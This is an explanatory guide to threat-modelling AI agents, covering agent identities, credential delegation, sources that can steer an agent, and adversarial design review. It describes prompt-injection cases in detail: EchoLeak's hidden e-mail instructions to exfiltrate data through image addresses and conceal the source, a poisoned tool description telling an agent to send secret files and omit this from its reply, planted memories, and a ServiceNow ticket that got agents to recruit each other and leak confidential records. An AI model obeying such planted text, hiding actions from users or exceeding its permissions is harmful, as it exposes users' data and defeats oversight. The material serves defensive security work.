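*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts ran from at least 8 to 18 August. The intruder used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's e-mail connection and used them to access a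 very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quotes a Google analyst who knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). The 700 figure is closer to a count of the organisations exposed through Drift, and 22 is a minimum for those harmed, since some victims may not have announced it.

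The theft began outside the victims' systems. Salesloft said in a statement, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, that the intruder had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) says the intruder moved from GitHub to AWS using access keys stored with the code, but it acknowledges filling gaps in the public account with informed speculation.

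SpecterOps, which sells software for mapping such routes, uses the Salesloft case to distinguish an access graph from an attack graph. An access graph records individual permissions, such as a developer's permission to read a code repository. An attack graph adds what each permission leads to. If the repository contains an AWS key, the developer can act as an AWS account, and if that account can obtain Salesforce tokens, the developer can read the customers' records. Reach is defined the same way, by following permissions until they lead to nothing new. This definition holds even if SpecterOps has details of the Salesloft route wrong.

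Access to Salesforce could also lead to access to other systems. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it. The intruder copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare does not ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some had done so. When the company searched the stolen text, it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which programs use to control its services. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

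A list of permissions might have shown Drift's access at Cloudflare as the right to read support cases. A reviewer would have had to search the text of those cases to discover that they also held customers' credentials. Larsen and colleagues recommend TruffleHog, a free program that looks for passwords and keys. The intruder appears to have used it too, based on Cloudflare's logs.

None of the published accounts describes anyone tricking the chatbot. The intruder took its access tokens and used them directly, so the damage depended on what those tokens could reach. Better instructions to the model or a filter on visitors' messages would have made no difference.

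### Whose identity the agent uses

When an agent can reach more than it should, the cause is often the identity chosen for it. An agent can run under an existing service account, with the permissions of the person it works for, or under its own identity. The choice also determines how much a company can learn from its logs about who caused an action.

An agent that runs under an existing service account gets every permission that the account's earlier programs needed. The logs also become ambiguous, because the database records the same account name whether the agent or one of those programs made the request. Several agents that share an account are equally hard to tell apart.

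If the agent uses a person's permissions instead, it can do no more than that person could. This prevents an employee from using the agent to act with the rights of a more powerful account, as the insider did in the agencies' scenario about security patches and firewall logs. But most people have far more access than any single task needs, and a successful prompt injection can make the agent misuse all of it, so an agent working for a finance director is a much more valuable target than the same agent working for a trainee.

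The user can lend these permissions by approving a token that lets the agent use particular services on the user's behalf. With Google Cloud's identity system for agents, the logs then show both the agent and the user. Alternatively, the user can start the agent on their computer, where it inherits their rights.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies local agents such as OpenClaw and Nanobot, which can use the command line, files, browser, stored credentials and messaging applications. Every component of these agents runs with the full privileges of the user who launches them, so no internal boundary contains a fault in one component. When such an agent sends a message from the user's account, the messaging service has no obvious way to record that the user didn't write it.

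Local agents usually have their own permission checks, but those checks can be flawed or missing, which is a good reason for a reviewer to count what they should block as reachable. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 public security advisories about flaws in OpenClaw's source code, including missing isolation between components and missing checks on who may do what. They wrote rules for finding such flaws from 229 of the advisories and tested them on the other 217. The better of their two rule sets, written for the code analysis tool CodeQL, found 75.1% of the flaws in the test group, while CodeQL's standard security rules found 13.8%.

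That is a large improvement, but a quarter of the flaws still went unfound, and on live code the rules raised so many false alarms that people had to sort through the results by hand. The advisories also come from one project, and their number partly reflects how many people looked for flaws. Even so, a reviewer has no easy way to confirm that a local agent's internal checks work. It is safer to assume the agent can do everything the user's account can do, unless something outside the agent restricts it.

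An agent with its own identity can start with very few permissions. On Google's platform, such an agent can by default write logs, call a model and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes, and an administrator grants any other access. The logs record the agent's identity, so reviewers can distinguish its actions from those of a nightly job.

If a developer deletes an agent that has its own identity, its permission grants stay in the records as inactive entries until someone removes them. A replacement gets a new identity even if its name and code are the same, so the administrator has to grant its permissions again. Google also lets an administrator grant a role to every agent in a project or organisation at once. It presents this as a convenience for basic permissions such as logging. A reviewer who looks only at grants in the agent's own name would miss these group grants.

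| Identity | What the agent can reach | What the log names |
|---|---|---|
| Existing service account | Everything the account's other programs need | The shared account |
| User's permissions through a token | The services the user approved | The user and the agent, if the platform records both |
| User's permissions on the user's computer | Everything the user can do | Usually only the user |
| Agent's own identity | Whatever administrators have granted, including to groups of agents | The agent, and the user if it acts for one |

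For most company agents, a separate identity is the best of these choices, but it doesn't limit the agent if administrators grant it too much access. In the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical case, the company gave its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts to reduce friction. An attacker who took over a minor tool gained all of that access and approved payments without setting off an alert. The audit logs looked legitimate because a trusted agent had carried out every action.

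Those logs correctly identify the program that approved the payments, but not the person who caused it to. Running the agent under a different identity would not fix this, because the cause may be a sentence in a document that the agent read a minute earlier. To trace the cause, the company would have to record what the agent had read before each action. The agencies warn that such logs become very large and often repetitive, so it is hard to extract useful information from them.

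### Passing work to other agents

Some agents hand parts of their work to sub-agents, which need credentials to do it. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compared passing on the main agent's credential unchanged with issuing a narrower one for each subtask. The unchanged credential was a bearer credential, which works for whoever holds it.

The experiment used an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and something to use it on, and 2,000 randomly generated cases in which an attacker controls a sub-agent. With the shared credential, the sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in every case. With narrowed credentials, it could reach exactly the actions in its subtask, an average of 1.5.

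The narrowing depends on a broker, a program between the agents and their tools. Each time one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that can remove permissions but not add them. The token is tied to the receiving agent and expires soon. The broker checks it at every tool call without using a model, which takes about 2.6 microseconds.

Both results follow almost directly from the set-up. Dantuluri and Sundi chose the size of the environment and assumed that the shared credential permitted everything, while the narrowed one permitted whatever the simulation had assigned. The results are more useful for showing how reach grows as a company adds tools. Each new tool extends the reach of a sub-agent with the shared credential, but not of one whose token doesn't mention that tool. The simulation used no language model, and it had an exact list of the actions each subtask needed,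 which a real company would have to work out.

The broker resisted 11 kinds of attack on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. However, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also impersonate the agent it belonged to, so the scheme is only as secure as the system that establishes each agent's identity.

Dantuluri and Sundi also examined three popular frameworks for building agents, and MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, to see what developers get without a broker. They ran only one of the four.

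| Software or standard | How they examined it | Limits on a hijacked agent by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it, with a script in place of the model | None |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code | None |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code | None |
| MCP | Read the authorisation specification | Partial |

The result is more a job left to the developer than a flaw in the three frameworks, since none of them claims to control permissions. MCP's specification restricts each token to one server, which stops an attacker from reusing it at another, but it doesn't require permissions to be reduced when one agent delegates to another. A reviewer should therefore assume that a sub-agent can reach everything its parent can until someone can point to the code that limits it.

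A search for passwords and tokens would not find tools that need no credential, but an agent can use these tools if it can connect to the server that offers them. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication.

Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product called LLM Shield that controls what agents can do. They have not released the broker they tested, so others cannot rerun the experiment. However, their case for narrowing also relies on the old principle of least privilege, which they apply to each handover.

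They report that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks, but it can only block those in which the attacker wants something outside the sub-agent's permissions. If the subtask is to email a customer, the token has to allow email to that customer. A hijacked sub-agent can then send the customer a false statement or another person's data, and the broker will let the call through because the token permits it.

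### Six rights at the support desk

The agent at the invented company uses the nightly job's service account. A reviewer checks what that account can do in each system that accepts it. The ticket system, customer database, payment system, mail server and wiki each keep their own permissions, so no single system has the whole list. Together, the five systems give the account six rights.

| Right the account holds | What the task needs | Excess reach |
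|---|---|---|
| Read any ticket | The ticket it is answering | All other tickets |
| Write any ticket | Saving a draft on that ticket | Any other change to a ticket |
| Read any customer record | The record of the customer who sent the ticket | All other customers' records |
| Issue refunds | Nothing | All of it |
| E-mail any address | Nothing, because staff send the replies | All of it |
| Read the wiki | Pages that help to answer the ticket | All other pages |

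The agent's access to refunds and e-mail is the easiest to judge, since its task involves neither. It is harder to judge how much wiki access is excessive, because the pages the agent needs vary by ticket and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

The reviewer then searches the tickets and the wiki for passwords and keys, as Cloudflare had to do after the theft. In this example the reviewer finds none, so for now the agent can reach only what its six rights allow. If a customer later pasted a password into a ticket, the agent could also reach whatever that password unlocks.

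The payment system's log shows the service account's name beside every refund. If a refund goes out at night while the job is running, the company can't tell from the log whether the job or the agent issued it, or whether a customer's ticket prompted it.

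## Finding out who and what can steer the agent

The company running the hypothetical support desk can't tell from its logs whose words prompted a refund, but it can work out in advance whose words could prompt one. The list of the agent's rights describes the damage it could do under someone else's control. A reviewer also needs a list of the people who could take control of it.

A source is a person, document, tool or other agent whose text enters the agent's input and can influence what it does. To find the sources, a reviewer can record all the text the software sends to the model during a few ordinary tasks and mark where each passage came from. A small sample will miss some sources, such as a tool the agent rarely calls, so the reviewer also looks through the agent's settings to find every connected tool, document store and memory.

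For each source, the reviewer asks who can write to it, when the agent reads it and whether it can change after someone has approved it.

| Source | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it | Can it change after approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone who can start a task, or who can get a user to click a link that fills in the request | At the start of a task and at each reply | Yes, with every request |
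| Messages | Anyone who has the address or can open the form | When a task concerns the message or a search returns it | Yes, with every message |
| Retrieved documents | Everyone with editing rights, and anyone whose text they paste in | When a search returns them | Yes, with every edit |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool's server | Usually in every task, even if the agent never calls the tool | Yes, unless the company enforces a fixed copy |
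| Tool results | The tool's operator, and anyone whose data the tool returns | After each call | Yes, with every call |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent was reading when it saved the memory | In later sessions, sometimes for other users | Yes, whenever the agent saves something |
| Other agents | Anyone who can write to those agents' sources | When the agents exchange work | Yes, whenever those agents or their sources change |

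The last column is almost all "yes", so approving a source mostly means approving the people who can write to it. Tool descriptions are the main exception, because a company can keep a copy and refuse any other version.

The second column is the hardest to fill in. Dehghantanha's survey can help, as it lists five kinds of adversary: an outsider who uses the agent like anyone else, someone who controls content the agent may read, someone who tampers with a component, an insider, and someone who has taken over a service the agent relies on. The survey also covers how long each kind of attack lasts. An instruction in a prompt lasts for one session, but a planted document works as long as it stays in the search index.

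People without editing rights can also be writers. If a support worker pastes a customer's e-mail into a wiki page, that customer has written part of the wiki. The reviewer therefore has to trace copied text the same way they trace credentials, until they find no new writers.

A request that appears to come from the user may have been written by somebody else. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. According to The Next Web, an employee who clicked a link to a genuine microsoft.com address could expose e-mails, calendar entries and files without typing a prompt. The link contained a prompt written by the attacker, and Copilot treated it as the employee's request. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* states that the company has fully mitigated the flaw.

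### Tool descriptions that carry instructions

A developer who connects a new tool usually checks what it does, but the tool's description can also influence how the agent uses other tools, because the model typically receives all the tool descriptions together.

*Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider's conference talk on threat modelling for agents, gives the example of a tool that checks a software project for outdated packages. The tool's description begins accurately but then cites an audit rule that requires the agent to read the project's password and settings files, pass their contents to the tool, and leave this step out of its reply to the user. The tool still checks the packages, so the developer gets the expected result. Each of the agent's actions is also permitted, since it may read the project's files and call the tool.

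Security researchers call this tool poisoning. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026 and flagged 47 (about 11%) for it. The servers came from public registries, code sites and internet scans, so the share could be quite different among servers that companies choose to connect. A flag also doesn't show that anyone meant harm.

A server can pass review with harmless descriptions and later replace them with harmful ones. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to systems that use MCP, calls this a rug pull. The protocol has no built-in check that a description is still the one somebody approved, and according to *MCP-38*, current client software does not alert users when a description changes.

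*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. None of the records contained the tools' definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. A reviewer therefore can't use the registry to look up what the agent would have read on the day of approval, and the company has to save its own copy of the definitions.

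Software can detect any change to a tool's description by comparing it with a saved copy, but a person still has to judge the change. Changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools in its sample by the latest versions and deprecated another 22.1%. An alert that a description has changed is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and a company that connects dozens of tools will need someone with time to read the new wording.

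A saved description also doesn't show what the tool's code does. *MCP-38* includes cases where the description stays the same but the operator changes the code, or an attacker compromises a library it uses. Harmful text can then arrive in the tool's results, so the reviewer should list descriptions and results as separate sources even when the same company writes both.

### Memory from an earlier session

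Many agents save notes for later use, such as a user's preferences or the state of a project. Through these notes, text that an agent reads during one task can influence it long after that task ends.

Microsoft (2026) found companies promoting themselves through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button is a link that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that note, it may treat it as the visitor's own preference weeks later, when the visitor wants advice on what to buy.

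Microsoft checked links in e-mail traffic for 60 days and identified 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Website owners could get the buttons from free software that its makers advertised as a way to become more visible in AI answers.

Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts changed an assistant's advice. The results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The study is good evidence that ordinary businesses will write to an agent's memory when they can.

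The example also shows why a reviewer should not record "the user" as the author of saved preferences. The visitor clicked the button, but the website's owner wrote the words. Unless the software stores the origin of each preference, nobody can tell afterwards whether it came from the user or from a page the user visited.

Some agents share memory between users. Schneider describes a document summary written for one user on Tuesday that becomes part of the input for another user on Friday. The second user may have no access to the original document and no reason to know it exists. Deleting the document would not help, because the summary would remain.

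### Other agents as sources

Agents that work together exchange requests and results as text. The receiving agent may treat this text as authoritative because it comes from another agent inside the company, even if that agent has just read a message from a stranger.

ServiceNow makes software that handles support tickets and other office work. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets agents find one another and pass on tasks they can't complete alone. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that, by default, agents published to the same channel joined the same team and could discover one another. Users often didn't realise this.

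Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One sorted and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello then created a user with few rights, who could submit tickets but not read other people's.

This user submitted a ticket and, in its description, instructed any agent that read it to copy in the text of another ticket, which the user had no right to open. If the agent could not do this alone, it was to look for agents that could. When the administrator later asked the sorting agent to deal with the ticket, it recruited the records agent, which copied the confidential text into the user's ticket, where the user could read it.

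The attack worked because Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of the person who starts the task, not those of whoever wrote the instruction. An attacker can put an instruction in a ticket and wait for someone with greater permissions to ask an agent about it. Only the administrator could use the channel, which limited who could start the agents, but anyone who could submit a ticket could still steer them.

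In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by e-mail. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on while the agents copied the ticket. But the attacks succeeded only when the agents' tools could run without a person approving each action.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings in November 2025 and quoted Costello as calling them alarming because this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm, but its account describes the settings in enough detail for customers to check their own.

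The findings involved no known victim, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, classes them as risk research, not an incident. They are separate from a flaw in Now Assist that AppOmni discovered and ServiceNow patched. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited that flaw before the fix. A customer who installed the patch would still have had to review the default settings.

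Schneider suggests trusting another agent only as much as its least trustworthy input. By this rule, a reviewer who lists the sorting agent as a source for the records agent must also list everyone who can submit a ticket. The rule is strict, because the sorting agent may well ignore an instruction planted in a ticket and pass on only a harmless summary. It is still needed because the records agent has no reliable way to tell whether the sorting agent did so.

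### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented case of an outsider's text reaching an agent that has an insider's access. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the material they can open, including their mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history. It adds the passages it finds to the model's input along with the question. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can add text to the material it searches by e-mailing an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs used this difference.

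The attack began with an e-mail from outside the company. Its instructions were worded as if for the human recipient, and the text never mentioned AI. The e-mail was long and covered many office subjects, such as leave and training new staff, so that Copilot's search would retrieve it for many different questions.

Some time later, the employee asked Copilot about one of these subjects. The search returned part of the e-mail, which put the attacker's text in the same input as confidential material the employee was allowed to see. The attacker had written instructions for the model to find the most sensitive information there and put it into the web address of an image. When Copilot's answer appeared, the employee's browser tried to load the image and sent the information out in the request.

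Microsoft allowed the page to load images only from approved addresses, which should have stopped this. But one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other sites, and that service passed the request to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to open the e-mail or click anything. The e-mail also contained an instruction not to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not name it as a source.

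Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source lead a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the model to a program that lets a less privileged program use resources it could not open itself. Copilot acted as this kind of program, known as a confused deputy, when it used the employee's access to follow a stranger's instructions.

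The title of Schneider's talk refers to how each part of the system could pass its own review. The table lists what these reviews might have confirmed and what each part depended on.

| Part | What its own review could confirm | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Mail system | It delivers outside mail to the right employee | A person reads the mail and decides what to do |
| Copilot's search | It returns only material the employee may open | Everything the employee may open can safely share one input |
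| Prompt injection filter | It blocks mail that plainly gives orders to an AI | Harmful instructions look different from ordinary office mail |
| Link filter | It removes outside links from answers | It recognises every way of writing a link |
| List of approved addresses | Images load only from those addresses | No approved address fetches content from elsewhere |
| Teams service | It fetches outside content, as designed | Nobody puts confidential data into the address |

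Schneider tells the audience that what went wrong wasn't a bug. That is true of the first two rows, where the parts did what Microsoft had built them to do, but not of the link filter, which missed a standard way of writing links. A thorough test of the filter alone could have found this gap. Ravia describes the attack as a chain of vulnerabilities, some of them traditional. But even a perfect link filter would have closed only one way of getting data out, and a stranger's e-mail could still have directed a search through an employee's files.

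Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. Ravia says Aim Labs knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to prevent the attack.

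The official severity scores differ mainly on whether the damage reached beyond the part that contained the flaw. The record published by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists a score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft, which judged that it did, and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, which judged that it did not. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity. Both rate the attack as easy to carry out and the loss of confidentiality as high. An assessor who sees Copilot as one product has some reason to give the lower score, but from the customer's side, the attack crossed from a stranger's e-mail to internal files.

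*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) uses the case to argue that Copilot should answer from internal material by default and include outside messages only when a user asks for them. Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack or test their proposals. Their main suggestion would address the cause more directly than another link filter, but it has a drawback, since employees often want an assistant to find something a customer or supplier wrote.

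A year later, SearchLeak followed the same pattern, combining three flaws that TechRadar notes could do little harm separately. A review that rated each flaw alone would probably have given all three a low priority.

### Twenty-four pairs at the support desk

A reviewer can pair each source with each right to avoid reviewing them in isolation. At the invented support desk, the agent has four sources: tickets written by customers, a wiki that any employee can edit, an outside company's shipping tool for locating parcels, and the support worker, who asks the agent for drafts and can add instructions. The agent's account has six rights, so there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs.

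For each pair, the reviewer asks whether the people behind the source could cause the action before the company added the agent. The table is made up for this example and is not a published method.

| Right | Customer's ticket | Wiki pages | Shipping tool | Support worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read any ticket | New | New | New | Allowed |
| Write any ticket | New | New | New | Allowed |
| Read any customer record | New | New | New | Allowed |
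| Issue refunds | New | New | New | New |
| E-mail any address | New | New | New | Allowed |
| Read the wiki | New | Allowed | New | Allowed |

Six pairs were already allowed. Five of them involve the support worker, who could already do everything on the list except issue refunds. The sixth is in the wiki column, because the employees who edit the wiki could already read it. The other 18 are new.

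When many people can write to a source, the reviewer judges it by the person with the fewest rights. Some wiki editors may work on the support desk and have access to customer records, but others work in the warehouse and have no access. Since the agent can't tell which of them wrote a sentence, "read any customer record" counts as new for the whole wiki.

The support worker's refund cell is easy to overlook because the worker is a trusted employee. The company had decided that support workers may not issue refunds, and the payment system enforced this by denying them permission. Now a worker could ask the agent to issue a refund, and the request would reach the payment system with only the service account's identity.

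Each new pair represents a trust assumption that the reviewer can state in one sentence. For example, the company now trusts that no customer's ticket will lead the agent to e-mail a stranger, and that the shipping company will never send back text that leads the agent to change a ticket. The developers only wanted to track parcels, and nobody at the company had decided to trust the shipping company with its customers' tickets.

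The 18 new pairs are not equally dangerous, but the table doesn't show how likely the agent is to follow a planted instruction or how much harm would result if it did. The table also covers only the sources and rights that the reviewer has found. If the developers later gave the agent a memory, the table would need a fifth column, and the reviewer would have to judge the memory by everyone whose text the agent might save in it.

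### The lethal trifecta

Some rights do little harm alone but are dangerous in combination. If a ticket leads the agent to read another customer's record, the information can leak outside only if the agent can also send it somewhere.

A well-known test is whether an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against agents that combine all three. An attacker can put an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent can then fetch the private data and send it out. EchoLeak had all three features, as Willison (2025) pointed out on the day it was disclosed.

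At the support desk, the test identifies a dangerous combination in the ticket column. Tickets are untrusted content because any customer can write one. Three of the agent's rights give it access to private data: other tickets, customer records and the internal wiki. Another right lets it e-mail that data to any address. A reviewer with time to examine only one combination in the table should choose this one.

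Data can leave by routes other than e-mail. In Costello's experiment, it left through a ticket that the attacker was allowed to read. If the invented company lets customers view their tickets online, an attacker could use the agent's right to write any ticket just as effectively as e-mail. Every call to the shipping tool also sends data to an outside company. This isn't among the six rights because the agent needs no permission from the service account to make the call.

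An agent can send private data to outside tools even when nobody is attacking it. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 on 20 everyday tasks, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Between 81% and 88% of the models' tool calls included private information that the tool did not need, such as the name of a cancer hospital when the name of the city would have been enough. Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced this to between 36% and 76%. These models are well behind current ones, so the rates may be lower today. The risk itself comes from giving an agent both private data and outside tools. At the support desk, for example, the agent could send a customer's whole complaint to the shipping company when a parcel number would do.

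A reviewer who applies the test to one agent at a time can also miss two agents that each lack one of the three features but have all three between them. This can happen when one agent reads messages from strangers and can pass requests to another that handles private records. Schneider asks whether any single session has all three features. The session is a better unit to review than the agent, provided that it includes every agent that takes part in the task.

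Willison presents his test as a test for data theft, so it leaves out harmful changes that leak nothing. In Microsoft's study of planted memories, for example, the harm is biased advice. More seriously, Costello's agents gave a user the administrator role, which required no private data and no message to the outside.

The support desk has the same gap. A ticket that leads the agent to issue a refund needs no secret and no e-mail, so the trifecta would not cover the four new pairs in the refund row. Even if the company withdrew the e-mail right, stopped customers from viewing tickets and disconnected the shipping tool, a customer might still be able to get a refund by wording the request the right way.

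## Reviewing the design as an attacker would

The company behind the invented support desk now has a table of 18 new pairs, each of which depends on a trust assumption, but nobody has yet tried to disprove these assumptions. In an adversarial review, people or programs try to show that the stated assumptions are false. Reviewers can do this on paper before anyone attacks the running agent, and even before the agent exists, when the design is still easy to change.

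### Who takes part and what they need

Some participants explain the system. At the support desk, these would be a developer of the agent, the owners of the five systems it can reach, and a support worker who knows what tickets look like. The others attack the design. They should be people who neither built the agent nor report to the person who wants it launched, because either would give them a reason to stop looking early. A small company could borrow an engineer from another team. For systems with powerful permissions, the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends regular reviews by third parties.

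Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* gives an example of what outside reviewers can contribute. The toolkit checks an agent's actions against a company's policies, and its threat model relies on those policies to stop many attacks. A team from the outside firm Periculo found several ways for an agent to run without effective checks. If nobody loads a policy file, the toolkit allows every action by default. A tool registered under an unexpected name can also escape a rule that uses its usual name. The toolkit's developers might have found these gaps eventually, but both depend on how customers set up the software, which its designers could easily take for granted.

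Along with the diagram, the reviewers should receive the list of the agent's rights as read from the live systems, the list of sources, the table that pairs rights with sources, the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions, and the current settings of every control. They also need any older threat models, because adding the agent may have made some of the assumptions in them false.

The reviewers finish with a list of assumptions. Each entry gives their verdict, the path to harm, whatever would still block that path, and the name of the person who has to act. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti) suggests that a useful threat description identifies the design flaw, explains why the threat matters, proposes a remedy, and is specific to the system. "The agent may be vulnerable to prompt injection" does none of this. A better entry would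 explain that any customer can write a ticket that leads the agent to issue a refund, that the payment system will pay because it accepts the nightly job's account, and that the agent needs an account without refund rights.

### Four steps for each assumption

1. Write the assumption as a sentence that could be false.
2. Suppose that it is false.
3. Trace what happens next across each trust boundary.
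4. Record what would still stop the harm.

A good starting claim names the source of the text the agent reads and the action that text might cause, as in "No customer's ticket will lead the agent to issue a refund." A single ticket could disprove that claim. "The agent handles tickets safely" is a poor start because people can disagree about what "safely" means.

Reviews can stall at the second step, when the reviewers ask what would happen if the model issued a refund. A developer may reply that the model has clear instructions and would never do so. That may well be true, but the reviewers can discuss likelihood later.

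The reviewers trace the consequences by following the text into the agent and the agent's requests out of it. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025) describes a shopping assistant whose user asks about the weather. The weather service returns a sunny forecast along with an instruction to buy a hundred copies of a book. Because the assistant can also make purchases, it could place the order. The support desk's shipping tool could cause harm in the same way.

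The table applies the four steps to some of the support desk's assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | What would still stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No ticket will lead the agent to issue a refund | The payment system accepts the service account and pays | Nothing |
| The shipping tool will return only parcel data | Its text can lead the agent to change other customers' tickets | Nothing |
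| No wiki page contains instructions for the agent | The page can affect every draft that uses it | A support worker, if the harm is visible in the draft |
| Support workers notice errors in drafts | A customer receives false or confidential information | Nothing |

A control belongs in the last column only if it would work in the case under review. Support workers read every draft reply, so they can catch a bad one, but they never see a refund that the agent issues directly. An entry of "nothing" is useful because it identifies an assumption that the company has to get right.

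### Treating the model as fully controlled by an attacker

Reviewers often find that a protection depends on the model behaving well. They can identify these cases by assuming that an attacker fully controls the model and checking which protections still work.

Brauchler (2024) proposed this approach in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* under the name Models-As-Threat-Actors. Brauchler, who leads AI security work at the consultancy NCC Group, argued that designers should deny a model any asset they would not give to an attacker. The 2025 talk turns this into an exercise in which reviewers replace every model in the design with an attacker and reassess the threats. For a more precise result, they do this only where a model receives untrusted data. The reason, according to NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, is that anyone who supplies a substantial part of a model's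 input can significantly manipulate its output and may control it completely.

In the support desk example, reviewers imagine that a stranger, rather than the agent, has logged in under the nightly job's account. They can't count the instruction to look up only "that customer" as a protection, because a stranger would ignore it. They also can't count the model's training to refuse suspicious requests, or a second model that screens tickets, since that model reads the attacker's text too. The remaining protections are the account's permissions, any ordinary code that checks the agent's calls, and the support worker who reads the drafts. Nobody at the company would have given a stranger that login, so the exercise makes the problem obvious even to people who know little about language models.

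The developers could fairly object that this rule overstates the risk. Models ignore many planted instructions, and an agent that obeys one in ten thousand is much safer than one that obeys half, but the rule treats both alike. It also rejects almost any agent that reads messages from strangers and can do something useful about them, including most of the agents a company would want.

But an attacker can try more than once. If a planted instruction has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand tickets succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a company might notice a thousand strange tickets. However, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a persistent attacker may need only one success and can adapt the attack to the defences.

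The rule also helps reviewers find harm that needs no attacker. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a method for assessing the risks of agents, describes a developer who asks an agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. In this scenario, the agent writes a database command that leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it cancels paid bookings as well. A reviewer who had asked what a hostile model could do to the bookings would already have found this risk. Giving the agent a read-only database login would prevent it.

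The objection is therefore right about likelihood, but reviewers should still use the rule first, to find out what the agent could do. They should then use evidence about how often models resist attacks to decide which findings are most urgent. If they start with likelihood, they may never trace the path.

### What the main methods find and cost

The four steps work only on assumptions that someone has identified. The table of sources and rights supplies many, and established methods can help find more.

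| Method | Where it starts | What it finds best | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE by component | Each element of the data flow diagram | Ordinary flaws, such as a missing login check | Long lists of threats, and attacks that cross several components are easy to miss |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Ten named risks | Known kinds of attack that the team forgot | Doesn't show where in the system to look |
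| MAESTRO | Seven layers of technology | Parts of the system that nobody reviewed | Can produce more recommendations than a team can handle |
| Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI* | Places where attacks enter and spread | Attacks made of several permitted steps | Needs workshops and people who can think like attackers |
| System-theoretic analysis | Losses the company wants to prevent | Harm without an attacker or a failed part | A lot of expert work |

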